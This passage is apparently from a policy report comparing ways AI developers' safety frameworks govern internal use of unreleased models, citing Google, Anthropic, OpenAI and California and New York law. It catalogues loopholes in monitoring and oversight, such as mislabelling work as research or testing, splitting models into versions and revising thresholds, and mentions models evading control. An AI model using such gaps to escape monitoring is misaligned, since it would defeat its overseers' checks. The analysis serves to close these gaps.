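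Real frameworks may also need more than three columns. Google would need two columns for internal use because it has stricter rules for high-risk internal deployments than for other work by its staff. OpenAI would also need a column for research, which it treats as a separate stage from internal and external deployment.

### A separate internal table

The company could instead give internal use a table of its own, with a column for its internal-use board:

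| Internal threshold | Security | Safeguards | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons 60 (Model B) | Strong | Named users and logs | Board |
| Research 40, and the model changes training code unchecked (Model C) | *Blank* | Monitoring and a tested way to undo changes | Board |
| Research 50 (Model A) | *Blank* | Monitoring and a second reviewer | Board |

The release table then has only two rows:

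| Release threshold | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons 60 | Strong | Refusal training and identity checks |
| Research 70 | Strong | Monitoring for misuse |

This layout has no blank external cells and doesn't repeat the internal entry at 70. It also has an obvious place for approval, whereas in the other layouts the company would have to explain the board's role in a note. These advantages matter if internal use has many thresholds of its own.

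The company has written the same requirement for a weapons score of 60 in the security columns of both tables, so it has to remember to change both whenever it revises one. Model B and the version on sale have very similar weights, so a thief would gain about as much from either. If the company raised the standard only in the release table, a thief would still have an easier way to steal nearly the same model.

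The two tables contradict each other outright if Model A's research score rises from 65 to 72. The release table requires strong weight security at that level. The internal table has no row at 70, because the safeguards for staff use do not change there, so A stays in the row for 50, where the security cell is blank. Because the company never plans to sell A, its staff may not think to check the release table. They would then leave A with ordinary protection, although its weights would be as dangerous if stolen as those of any product with the same score.

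The company could add a row at 70 to the internal table just to change the security level. A better solution is to take security out of both the internal-use and release tables and put it in a single list that covers every model, released or not. The list and the two tables would each have their own thresholds.

Google already has part of this arrangement, because its tables contain only security levels and it sets out its deployment rules elsewhere. It could add an internal tier with new thresholds without changing those tables. Anthropic could have done something similar under version 2.2, in which each threshold could require security safeguards, deployment safeguards or both. OpenAI would have to rewrite more, because it lists security controls together with the safeguards for each kind of deployment.

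## Which design makes it clearer what rule applies

A safeguard table is useful only to people who can tell which row applies to them. An engineer who wants to connect a new model to the training cluster has to find the row before starting. Months later, an outside reviewer may want to check that the company used the right one. Both need to answer three questions from the text:

1. Does the rule cover this model in this use?
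2. When does the duty begin?
3. What must the company do?

The text is clear on a question if two careful readers who know the same facts would give the same answer. Engineers and outside reviewers rarely do know the same facts. An engineer can see what the model is connected to and ask colleagues how the company interprets its policy, while a reviewer has only the published text and whatever the company chooses to disclose. A rule that works well for staff may therefore be almost impossible for reviewers to check.

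An extended-level framework in its simplest form is easy for both of them, because they need only the model's level to find the row. It gets harder when a developer treats some internal models or uses differently from others. All three developers have done this, and each relies on a phrase to mark the difference.

### Google's "high-risk internal deployment"

Google uses this phrase throughout its rules on AI research and misalignment in section 3 of its framework, but defines it only in the glossary, which it added in April 2026. The two examples there settle only the easy cases. Someone who asks a model to write tests for training code may be automating ML R&D, which is one of the examples, or may just be getting help with a routine task. Google doesn't say what level of access or supervision separates the two.

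The definition also fits badly with the oversight TCL. Google defines high-risk internal deployments by their potential to enable severe threats, while its TCLs cover harm that is significant but not severe. On a literal reading, an internal use that could cause only significant harm is not high-risk, so the safeguards Google wrote for that degree of harm don't apply to it. Google probably meant something broader, but engineers shouldn't have to guess what the definition covers.

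When Google announced the previous version in September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) described the trigger for an internal safety case as a "large-scale" rollout. A company can make that wording precise by choosing a number, such as 500 users. The newer wording is harder to apply because it depends on a use's potential to enable severe threats, which can't be counted. But it fits the danger better, since it covers a single agent in charge of security software, which a rule about scale might miss.

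It is clearer when the duty starts, because Google must accept the remaining risk before a high-risk deployment begins. But the engineer must also know whether the model has reached a CCL or TCL, and Google may not have finished assessing that.

### Anthropic's "significantly exceed"

Under Anthropic's framework, an internal model belongs in a Risk Report if its risks from misalignment or automated research could "significantly exceed" those of models in a previous report. Anthropic uses the same words for the separate analysis due within 30 days, but compares the model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards.

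The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose Anthropic scored risk in points and "significantly" meant at least 3 points. The last Risk Report covered a model at 10, and a system card has since covered one at 15. A new internal model at 16 would have to go into the next Risk Report, because it is 6 points above the model in the last one. It would not need its own analysis within 30 days, because it is only 1 point above the model in the system card. This spares Anthropic from publishing nearly the same analysis twice, but staff have to notice that the comparison has changed.

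Anthropic has no such score, and real comparisons are less clear-cut. One example is Model 2, the internal model it disclosed in August 2026. Lü Qian (2026) reports two of Anthropic's measurements in *Chinese Models in Close Pursuit, Anthropic Discloses New Model and Safety Incidents Before IPO*. On 449 real research problems from inside the company, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, Anthropic's released flagship. On an index of general capability, it was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic considered it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Reasonable people could disagree about whether that improvement is significant, and capability is only one part of risk.

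Model 2's appearance in the August report does not settle the question either, because Anthropic may include models voluntarily. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trained without intending to release, so staff may have to make this judgement often. The minimum case, a model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research, is easier to apply because staff know whether anyone is supervising the work.

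It is fairly clear that Anthropic must publish an analysis once the phrase applies, but an engineer who wants to know what has to happen before internal use must look outside the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on review before internal deployment and an appendix on monitoring. These descriptions are partly binding, so some of Anthropic's working rules are in a document that it replaces every three to six months.

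Employees can at least ask for help. According to Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and since February 2026 staff have been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations. At least 200 employees also receive the full Risk Report.

Outsiders have much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it made no redactions. The policy requires an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar. The August report also described the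 company as of 15 July, a month before publication. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but was now quite long.

### OpenAI's line between research and internal deployment

For OpenAI, internal deployment begins when employees use a model outside its isolated research environment. An engineer can usually check this because it depends on where the model runs. Classification is harder when the model stays in that environment but its output is used elsewhere. If a researcher copies code the model wrote there into the company's main codebase, the model is still at the research stage based on where it runs. But it may already be in internal deployment under the definition Stix and colleagues use, because the company is relying on its output.

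Until August 2026, OpenAI used this distinction to help decide which work to monitor, and some research that used tools was wrongly left unmonitored. OpenAI has since tied monitoring mainly to a model's capability and its use of tools. An engineer can check whether a run uses tools without deciding what kind of work it is.

At OpenAI's High threshold, staff often have to classify work as development or deployment. They avoid this difficulty at the Critical threshold, because OpenAI requires safeguards there during both.

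An outside reader could also misunderstand the scope of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, but it defines systemic risk to include severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models. Someone who read only that definition would expect the framework to cover internal use fully.

An engineer would get roughly these answers from the three companies:

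| Question | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover this use? | Clear for the glossary's examples, unclear for most coding | Clear for large-scale autonomous research, otherwise a judgement | Usually clear from where the model runs |
| When does the duty begin? | Before the use starts | When the company decides that the risk is significantly greater | Before the model leaves the research environment |
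| What must the company do? | Apply safeguards and approve the remaining risk, with a safety case at a CCL | Publish an analysis | Review the model, then monitor it |

An outside reviewer can answer the third question for each company from published documents, but needs the company's records for most of the first two. Extended levels therefore make it easier for outsiders to tell which rule applies once a developer has released a model and published its level. A reviewer can then look up the internal safeguards without knowing what staff did with the model, unless the internal rules make exceptions. Extended levels don't have this advantage for models that the developer never releases.

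A separate tier can be clearer for staff if they can see its trigger, such as permission to change training code. A fixed wait, like the 14 days Amodei announced for new models, gives the clearest start date, as long as everyone agrees when training ended.

### Evidence from a survey and a scoring study

The main studies of the clarity of companies' rules were not designed to compare extended levels with separate tiers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, surveyed companies about "broad internal deployment" and published the answers in December 2025. Its results list OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though not every company gave a usable answer to every question.

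The institute asked companies whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. One company said before, one said after, and one had finished only the tests for certain dangers, such as scheming and cyberattacks. The institute also asked how much safety testing each company required for internal deployment. One had no formal requirements, while another made the same effort as for release. When asked about particular safeguards, one company replied that each depended on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use, which may well be true but which nobody outside the company could check.

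OpenAI replied that models at its Critical threshold would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. It had given the Future of Life Institute the same answer in July. OpenAI didn't mention its framework's rule for large-scale internal deployment of models at High in cybersecurity, so a reader of the survey could easily have concluded that it had no internal safeguards below Critical. Its statement that it had no Critical models is now out of date, since it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026.

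The survey is weak evidence about design because it compares how strict a company's internal and external requirements are, but not whether they begin at different thresholds, so a company with either design could have given any of these answers.

The larger study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have improved a good deal by adopting practices already in their rivals' frameworks.

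Much of the problem was vague wording. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues found it hard to predict what companies would do or tell afterwards whether they had kept their commitments.

Anthropic's first place is weak evidence for extended levels, even though its policy used them at the time. The score covers the whole framework, including subjects such as governance that have little to do with internal thresholds. For example, Anthropic did well for having an executive responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues also graded whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and a company's practice may differ from its documents.

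The 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues is more useful for choosing a design, although it contains proposals rather than measurements. It lists four kinds of information that developers should disclose about internal models: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In an extended-level framework with no exceptions for particular uses, an outside reviewer needs only the capabilities to tell which rule applies. For a separate tier with a usage threshold, the reviewer also needs the usage information, which is harder to publish safely because a list of the systems an agent can reach would also help an attacker.

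### Why Anthropic dropped fixed levels

One reason Anthropic gave for moving away from fixed safety levels is that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, so one label for both would come too early for one danger or too late for the other. For this reason, in March 2025 Anthropic dropped its early promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

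This reason modestly favours a separate tier. If the thresholds for two dangers need not coincide, the thresholds for internal use and release need not coincide either. But an extended-level framework can avoid most of the problem by giving each danger its own thresholds, as Google does with its CCLs. Anthropic objected to a single set of levels for every danger, which is different from a single threshold for every use.

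The current policy's other reason is that a specific list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". Anthropic now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make about the remaining risk. Either design can accommodate this change, because it concerns what goes in the cells of the table. If anything, it favors extended levels, because a company that asks for a strong argument can put the same sentence in the internal and external columns and let the arguments differ, whereas it would need two lists of specific controls.

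Another reason Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 was that it worried less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone. This explains why many former requirements became recommendations, but it is not relevant to the choice of design.

Critics reply that flexible wording is much harder to check. Stelling and colleagues make this point about phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies often attach to serious steps like pausing development. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the rewrite, recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic concedes part of the criticism, acknowledging that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

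A small lapse from 2024 supports the critics. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It believed the extra time had improved the tests, and its next policy clarified how the interval was defined and extended it to six months. The lapse hardly mattered for safety, but staff could identify it because the policy set a specific deadline. They could not have identified such a delay under a rule that required a "strong argument" but set no deadline.

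Precise wording helps less when nobody knows how to measure what it describes. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years' progress in one would be 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would give only 3 × 9 = 27, even if it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress.

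Anthropic had to revise the threshold again in July, deciding that steady progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Testing a model against such a threshold is also hard. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 in February was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

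The critics are right about duties, deadlines and access, which a company can write down exactly. Their argument is weaker for research ability, where a figure that looks exact may really be a judgement by a few colleagues. Precise wording helps a separate tier most when its triggers are permissions, and least when the tier only adds a second set of capability scores that nobody can measure well.

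### The cost of a second set of thresholds

A separate tier can make the rules harder to follow by adding to them. OpenAI's two frameworks are an example, although the second, the Frontier Governance Framework, is for legal compliance rather than internal use. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. But the Preparedness Framework uses "severe" only for thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Whether a danger counts as severe could therefore depend on which framework an employee consults.

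A company can make it clearer which rule applies by putting both sets of thresholds in one document, with one list of definitions and one revision history. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and still listed the last as current on 2 December. If it had also kept a separate internal policy and revised it five times on other dates, staff would have had ten changes to follow. A reviewer checking the rules for a particular day would have had to find the right version of each policy.

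One advantage of separate revisions is speed. Internal rules may need to change within days of an incident, while a company may want months to reconsider its whole framework. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August 2026, long before it had a new Preparedness Framework. A company could get the same speed by letting staff add internal safeguards immediately and requiring a full review only to remove them.

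People may also disagree about which tier governs a model used both internally and by customers, such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic's staff use heavily. The answer is fairly simple: the internal rules apply to staff use, the release rules apply to customer use, and the stricter of the two security requirements applies to the weights. An internal board could then restrict what the model does inside the company without overruling the committee that approved its sale.

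Contractors are a harder case because they can look like insiders or outsiders. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. Lü explains that a software setting meant only for internal use had accidentally switched off the filters for about 50,000 outside contractors. It had also switched off logging, which helped the mistake go unnoticed from May 2025 to April 2026. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

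A framework could cause the same confusion, although ambiguous policy wording did not cause that accident. Google defines internal deployment as use restricted to its employees and external deployment as release to entities outside the company. A contractor working on Google's own systems does not clearly fit either definition. Classifying such contractors correctly matters more when a company's internal and external rules differ more. The company could specify which contractors count as staff and apply the release rules to everyone else.

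## Loopholes in each design

A loophole lets a developer comply with the text of a framework without managing the risk it addresses. A team that follows every rule in good faith may still use a dangerous model under ordinary controls because the model's test is not due yet or because someone classified the work in a category with lighter rules.

A developer uses the function R(c, u) to look up safeguards for the capabilities it has recorded for a model and the use its staff have declared. Loopholes can arise if the record is out of date, the declaration is wrong, R has a gap, or the developer changes R. Extended levels depend heavily on the record, because one classification sets the safeguards for every use. Separate tiers draw more boundaries between uses, so they depend more on the declaration.

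### Classification that waits for release

Google carries out a critical capability assessment, its full test of a model against its capability levels, before a new model's first external deployment. If Google never releases the model, that deadline never arrives. Four other provisions could still reach an unreleased model:

| Provision | How it could apply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management throughout development | Google examines various checkpoints before and after deployment | Google does this "as appropriate" |
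| Checks for material changes in capability | Google runs them after post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run | They compare a version with the last one that had a full assessment, and a new model has no such version |
| Approval of high-risk internal deployments | A governance body must accept the risk before the use starts | Google must already know that the model has reached a level |
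| Evidence from Google's own research | Faster progress inside the company can show that a model has reached a research level | Google "may" use this evidence |

Google's framework does not forbid deploying a model internally before assessing it. The only fixed deadline for an assessment is external deployment, so Google could wait until then, though it may well test its internal models early. One could read the framework more strictly, because it deems a model acceptable for further development and deployment if an assessment shows that it has reached none of the levels. An unassessed model has not met that condition, so one could argue that nobody should deploy it, even internally.

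Late classification is most serious for extended levels, because it delays the safeguards for every use at once. A separate tier has the same weakness if it relies on test scores. It avoids the problem if it is triggered by something like permission to change training code, since no test is needed to confirm that the model has that permission.

Google could close the gap by requiring the full assessment before the first high-risk internal use or the first release, whichever comes sooner. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. That evaluation tested the model's behaviour, so a developer would also need to test its abilities.

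### Blank entries for internal use

Google's misuse levels and OpenAI's biology row require no deployment safeguards for internal use. Google has at least explained why it considers its ordinary controls enough "at this stage", and it continues to monitor the risk from insiders. But that explanation can go out of date. Google has only one CCL for each kind of misuse, so there is no higher level that would prompt it to reassess its controls when a model far exceeds the first. Google reviews the whole framework at least once a year, but models can improve a great deal between reviews.

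Empty cells are mainly a problem for extended levels, because a company adding an internal-use column to a table about customers can easily leave some blank. Writing a separate internal tier from scratch requires listing the dangers first. An easy fix is to require every internal cell to contain either a safeguard or a reason for having none, along with a finding that would reopen the question. For biology, that finding might be that a helpful-only model gives staff better advice than the company's own experts could.

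### Work labelled development, research or testing

Google exempts further development from deployment safeguards even at its highest research level. Suppose a half-trained model writes the exercises for the next phase of its own training. This is further development, but it also looks like automating AI research, which Google gives as an example of a high-risk internal deployment. Without a rule for such cases, busy staff will probably treat them as exempt because that involves less work.

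Google's exemption is part of an extended-level framework, but separate tiers are more exposed to this loophole because each new boundary adds a label that teams could misapply. For example, Wang's proposed waiting period exempts safety testing, so a team that wanted a new model's help with its code could describe the work as a coding test.

The research label can also cover very large projects. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that OpenAI combined 10,000 agents at the research stage to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid dynamics. OpenAI cites such arrangements as one reason for its strict controls on research, which rely on isolation and monitoring. An OpenAI team would therefore have much less reason to mislabel its work as research than if research were exempt, because it would still face safeguards, though different ones.

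A developer can also define internal use by what happens to the model's output. Work counts as internal use, whatever the project is called, once code the model writes goes into the developer's systems or data it generates trains a different model. A partly trained model that writes its own training exercises remains a borderline case, which the developer could settle by counting the work as internal use unless a person checks the exercises.

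### Models that never leave the research stage

A company that reviews models when they move between stages may leave a model in an early stage indefinitely. Staff could use it heavily for a year without asking to move it, and no review would be required. This loophole affects separate tiers most, although Google's release-based deadline can have the same effect.

The main model involved in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident was a research model not planned for release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Neither design would have covered it automatically. OpenAI's extended levels required no safeguards against misalignment for evaluations below Critical. A separate tier that applied only once employees started using a model for ordinary work would not have covered it either.

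The monitoring rule that OpenAI adopted in August would have covered this case, because it includes evaluations with tools whether or not OpenAI plans a release. But the rule starts at Sol's level of capability, so OpenAI would have had to recognise how capable the model was. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A trigger based on tools alone would not have depended on OpenAI's estimate of the model's capability, though OpenAI would then also have to monitor many weak models. The case therefore favours usage thresholds, provided they cover tests and training.

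OpenAI (2026) later deactivated the model, encrypted it, and restricted researchers' access to it. A time limit would force a company to make such a choice earlier. For example, staff would have to stop using a model after 60 days of use at the research stage unless it passed the review for the next stage.

### Gaps between tiers

Separate tiers can become inconsistent when a company updates only one of them. OpenAI's two frameworks show what such a mismatch might look like, although they do not divide internal use from release. OpenAI estimates the risks from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework, and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. The documents have different purposes, so the lists need not match. But if two tiers of one policy differed like this, a team whose model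 posed a risk covered by only one tier could satisfy the other and believe it had finished.

Anyone who changes one tier should have to check the other, and the stricter requirement should apply until they do. Extended levels need this rule less because they list the internal and external entries side by side.

A developer's rules may also leave out its partners. Internal rules may not cover them because they are not employees, and the developer may exempt them from its release rules. Google may skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body first finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the critical capability levels. This condition is sensible because it makes Google assume the worst about a model it hasn't assessed.

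The exemption for trusted testers creates a possible loophole. Google requires the full assessment before the "first external deployment", which could be read literally to mean the release to trusted testers. A later public release would then not need the assessment. Google is very unlikely to have intended this, and it could prevent the misreading by requiring the assessment before the first deployment that is not exempt.

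Partners also have too many kinds of access to fit under one label. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes two OpenAI programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, that give vetted outsiders stronger capabilities than the public gets. For those users, the developer mostly needs release safeguards such as identity checks. For a partner whose agents work on the developer's own training code, it needs internal safeguards too. Separate tiers are more likely than extended levels to miss a partner, because the partner may not meet the entry conditions of either tier. The developer can close this gap by applying the release rules to everyone outside the company and adding the internal rules for anyone who works on its systems.

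### Splitting a model into versions

Under both designs, a developer can avoid reassessment by treating each small improvement as a new version. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment when a model is at least 3 points riskier than before, and the developer last assessed a version at 10 points. It then builds versions at 12, 14 and 16. Each is only 2 points above the one before it, so the rule never triggers if "before" means the previous version. If it means the last assessed version, the rule triggers at 14.

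Google's comparison is better because it measures capability gains against the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, so small gains add up. Anthropic compares an internal model with all the models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, which has much the same effect.

Google also treats checkpoints as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. This is the nearest thing in its framework to a rule against splitting, because renaming a checkpoint doesn't make it a new model. The drawback is that Google fully assesses every new model before release, but reassesses a new version only if it has gained materially in capability and the gain could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google therefore relies on lighter checks to detect when further training has transformed an old model.

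A developer could also divide a task among several models, none of which reaches a threshold alone. Comparing versions doesn't detect this, so the developer has to test the combined system that staff use.

### Moving a threshold as models approach it

A developer can also avoid a duty by rewriting the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, while its models were approaching it. The revisions kept one way to reach the threshold, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, but changed the other, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

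Let r be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, and e the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Under the April version, the acceleration test required

r ≥ 2e

In July, Anthropic added a comparison with h, the fastest rate it had observed without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models:

r ≥ 2 × max(e, h)

Suppose progress has held steady at 10 points a year, its fastest rate before AI helped, but would have fallen to 4 without AI. The models would meet the April test, which requires 8 points, but not the July test, which requires 20. Anthropic also made the threshold harder to reach by tightening another condition. It was enough in April that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, but in July it had to seem likely to.

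Anthropic described the April revision as mostly a clarification, with some substantive changes to match its original intent. It explained the July revision more fully, saying that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that progress may stay steady if it is steady because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but AI would then be doing much of the research, and people could lose track of the work even though its total speed had not changed. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers part of that danger through its conditions on reliance and access.

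The July change is more worrying because the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so by raising it Anthropic also postponed its duties on outside review and possible delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* criticizes Anthropic's flexibility more generally. It notes that in February 2026 Anthropic walked back a pledge to pause, and says there is no referee.

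The timing and direction of the revisions justify suspicion, but they don't show that Anthropic was trying to escape a duty. It published its reasons with the new wording, and not all of its revisions that year loosened a threshold. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it requires less harm but arguably more ability. The April wording covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can replace scarce world-leading specialists, and it includes weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's.

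A developer could loosen a threshold under either design, but the change would be less noticeable with a separate internal threshold because customers would see no difference in the developer's products. Anthropic's board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. A stronger rule would keep the old threshold in force for every model that already exists or is in training. The company could also publish the assessment result under both the old and new wording, so readers could see whether the revision changed it.

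### How well the general repairs work

Four repairs would each help with several loopholes. One is to apply the stricter rule whenever a classification is in doubt. OpenAI did this for Astra in August, more than three weeks before the model was confirmed to be Critical. Waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under the weaker rule during that time. The tighter security caused very costly delays to frontier research, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved projects to more secure environments.

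A default like this works only if someone notices the doubt. OpenAI underestimated the model in the July incident, so nobody would have applied the default to it. A missing or expired assessment is a better trigger, because staff can check a date even when they feel sure about a model. The meaning of "stricter" is also clear for security levels and monitoring, but not for every safeguard. For example, refusal training is not a stricter form of a named-user list.

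Another fix is to classify each model once for all uses, before staff begin working with it. This would stop a developer from delaying classification until release, and both tiers would rely on the same evidence. But early results go out of date as training continues, and some failures appear only once employees use the model. The developer therefore needs to repeat the assessment and leave a safety margin for capability gains between assessments. Google's alert thresholds provide this margin by flagging models that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. For example, if scores rise 2 points a month, the developer assesses models every six months and the threshold is 70, the alert should come at 58.

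An anti-circumvention clause would forbid staff to divide, rename or reschedule work in a way that removes a safeguard. It should be based on effect rather than intent, because many loopholes are accidents and intent is hard to prove. Its main value may be that employees could report the use of a loophole as a breach, since using one currently breaks no rule. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The clause would be of little use against revised thresholds, because the people who would enforce it also write the policy.

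Outside review is the best answer to that problem, but a narrow review can miss loopholes. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of the substance of its decisions. A company that had used a loophole could easily pass such a check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, with protocols for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. Each has an agreed scope, so an assessor assigned to monitoring systems might never see a project that staff had left out of monitoring by calling it research. Reviewers need a list of all the company's strong models and what they are doing, including those the company thinks its rules do not cover.

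### Models A, B and C

The loopholes affect the three invented models differently. Suppose neither company has made any of these repairs, and both have the kinds of exemption found in real frameworks:

| Model | How it could escape the extended-level company's rules | How it could escape the separate-tier company's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A: strong at AI research, never for sale | The company tests models only before release, so nobody notices if A's research score passes 70 | Staff keep A at an exempt research stage |
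| B: helpful-only version of a product | Staff call all use of B testing, or apply the lower score of the version on sale | The same, and outside testers of B fall between the two tiers |
| C: checkpoint that edits training code | C needs no loophole, because no rule applies at its score of 45 | Staff call the edits a test, or a person approves each change without reading it |

Before any fixes, the separate-tier company has more loopholes because it has more boundaries. Its staff could exempt all three models from the rules by choosing convenient labels. The extended-level company has fewer boundaries, but models A and C can operate under ordinary controls even if everyone describes them accurately.

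If both companies classified models before staff used them, defined use by what happens to the output, and tested B itself, both would control B. The extended-level company would add requirements for A if its research score reached 70, but not at 65, and would require nothing of C. The separate-tier company would cover all three. Its weakest point would be the reviewer who approves C's changes without reading them. It could address this by planting a few faulty changes and counting how many the reviewer catches.

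With the repairs, the separate tier leaves fewer loopholes than extended levels do. But a company that doubts it can keep its labels accurate would do better with extended levels and a lower research threshold, even though this would require unnecessary safeguards for some of its products.

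## Rules for use before release in AI law and in other hazardous industries

Until recently, AI companies alone decided whether their safety frameworks covered internal use. California now requires large developers to address it, New York will from January 2027, and the EU arguably does too, though less directly. None of them prescribes a separate internal tier. Regulators of dangerous microbes, chemicals and pesticides have regulated work before release separately for decades, and they often require permission from someone outside the organisation doing the work.

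### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, its rules on internal use apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

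California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, so it never has to publish one for a model that only its staff use. It has other duties for internal use:

- Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
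- The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- It must explain how it protects unreleased weights against insiders as well as outsiders.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

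A company can meet these requirements with either design. California's law expressly allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" but does not require them. It covers the decision to deploy a model and the decision to use it extensively inside the company in the same clause, which suits a shared set of levels. However, a company that reviews models only before release would have trouble describing how it makes the internal decision.

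Delaney and colleagues, who proposed internal risk reports while at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that California sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company could write that its ordinary controls are enough. It would then have to keep those controls, because California forbids materially false statements about following a framework. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

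A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company that raises a threshold therefore has to explain why, but the old threshold does not stay in force for existing models.

The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that makes few assessments has little to summarise. This weakness matters for the choice of design. In the earlier example, the extended-level company has no rule requiring it to assess Model A, its unreleased research model, at a research score of 65, while the separate-tier company would already have an assessment from its board's review.

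The summaries are confidential. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Outsiders will learn about these assessments mainly from companies that choose to publish their own accounts.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they align the act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

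New York copied California's clauses on internal use almost word for word, including the permission for several tiers of thresholds, so it also allows either design. The bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026) differs mainly in how much power the state has:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or a reasonable schedule the company sets | Three months, or a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
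| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

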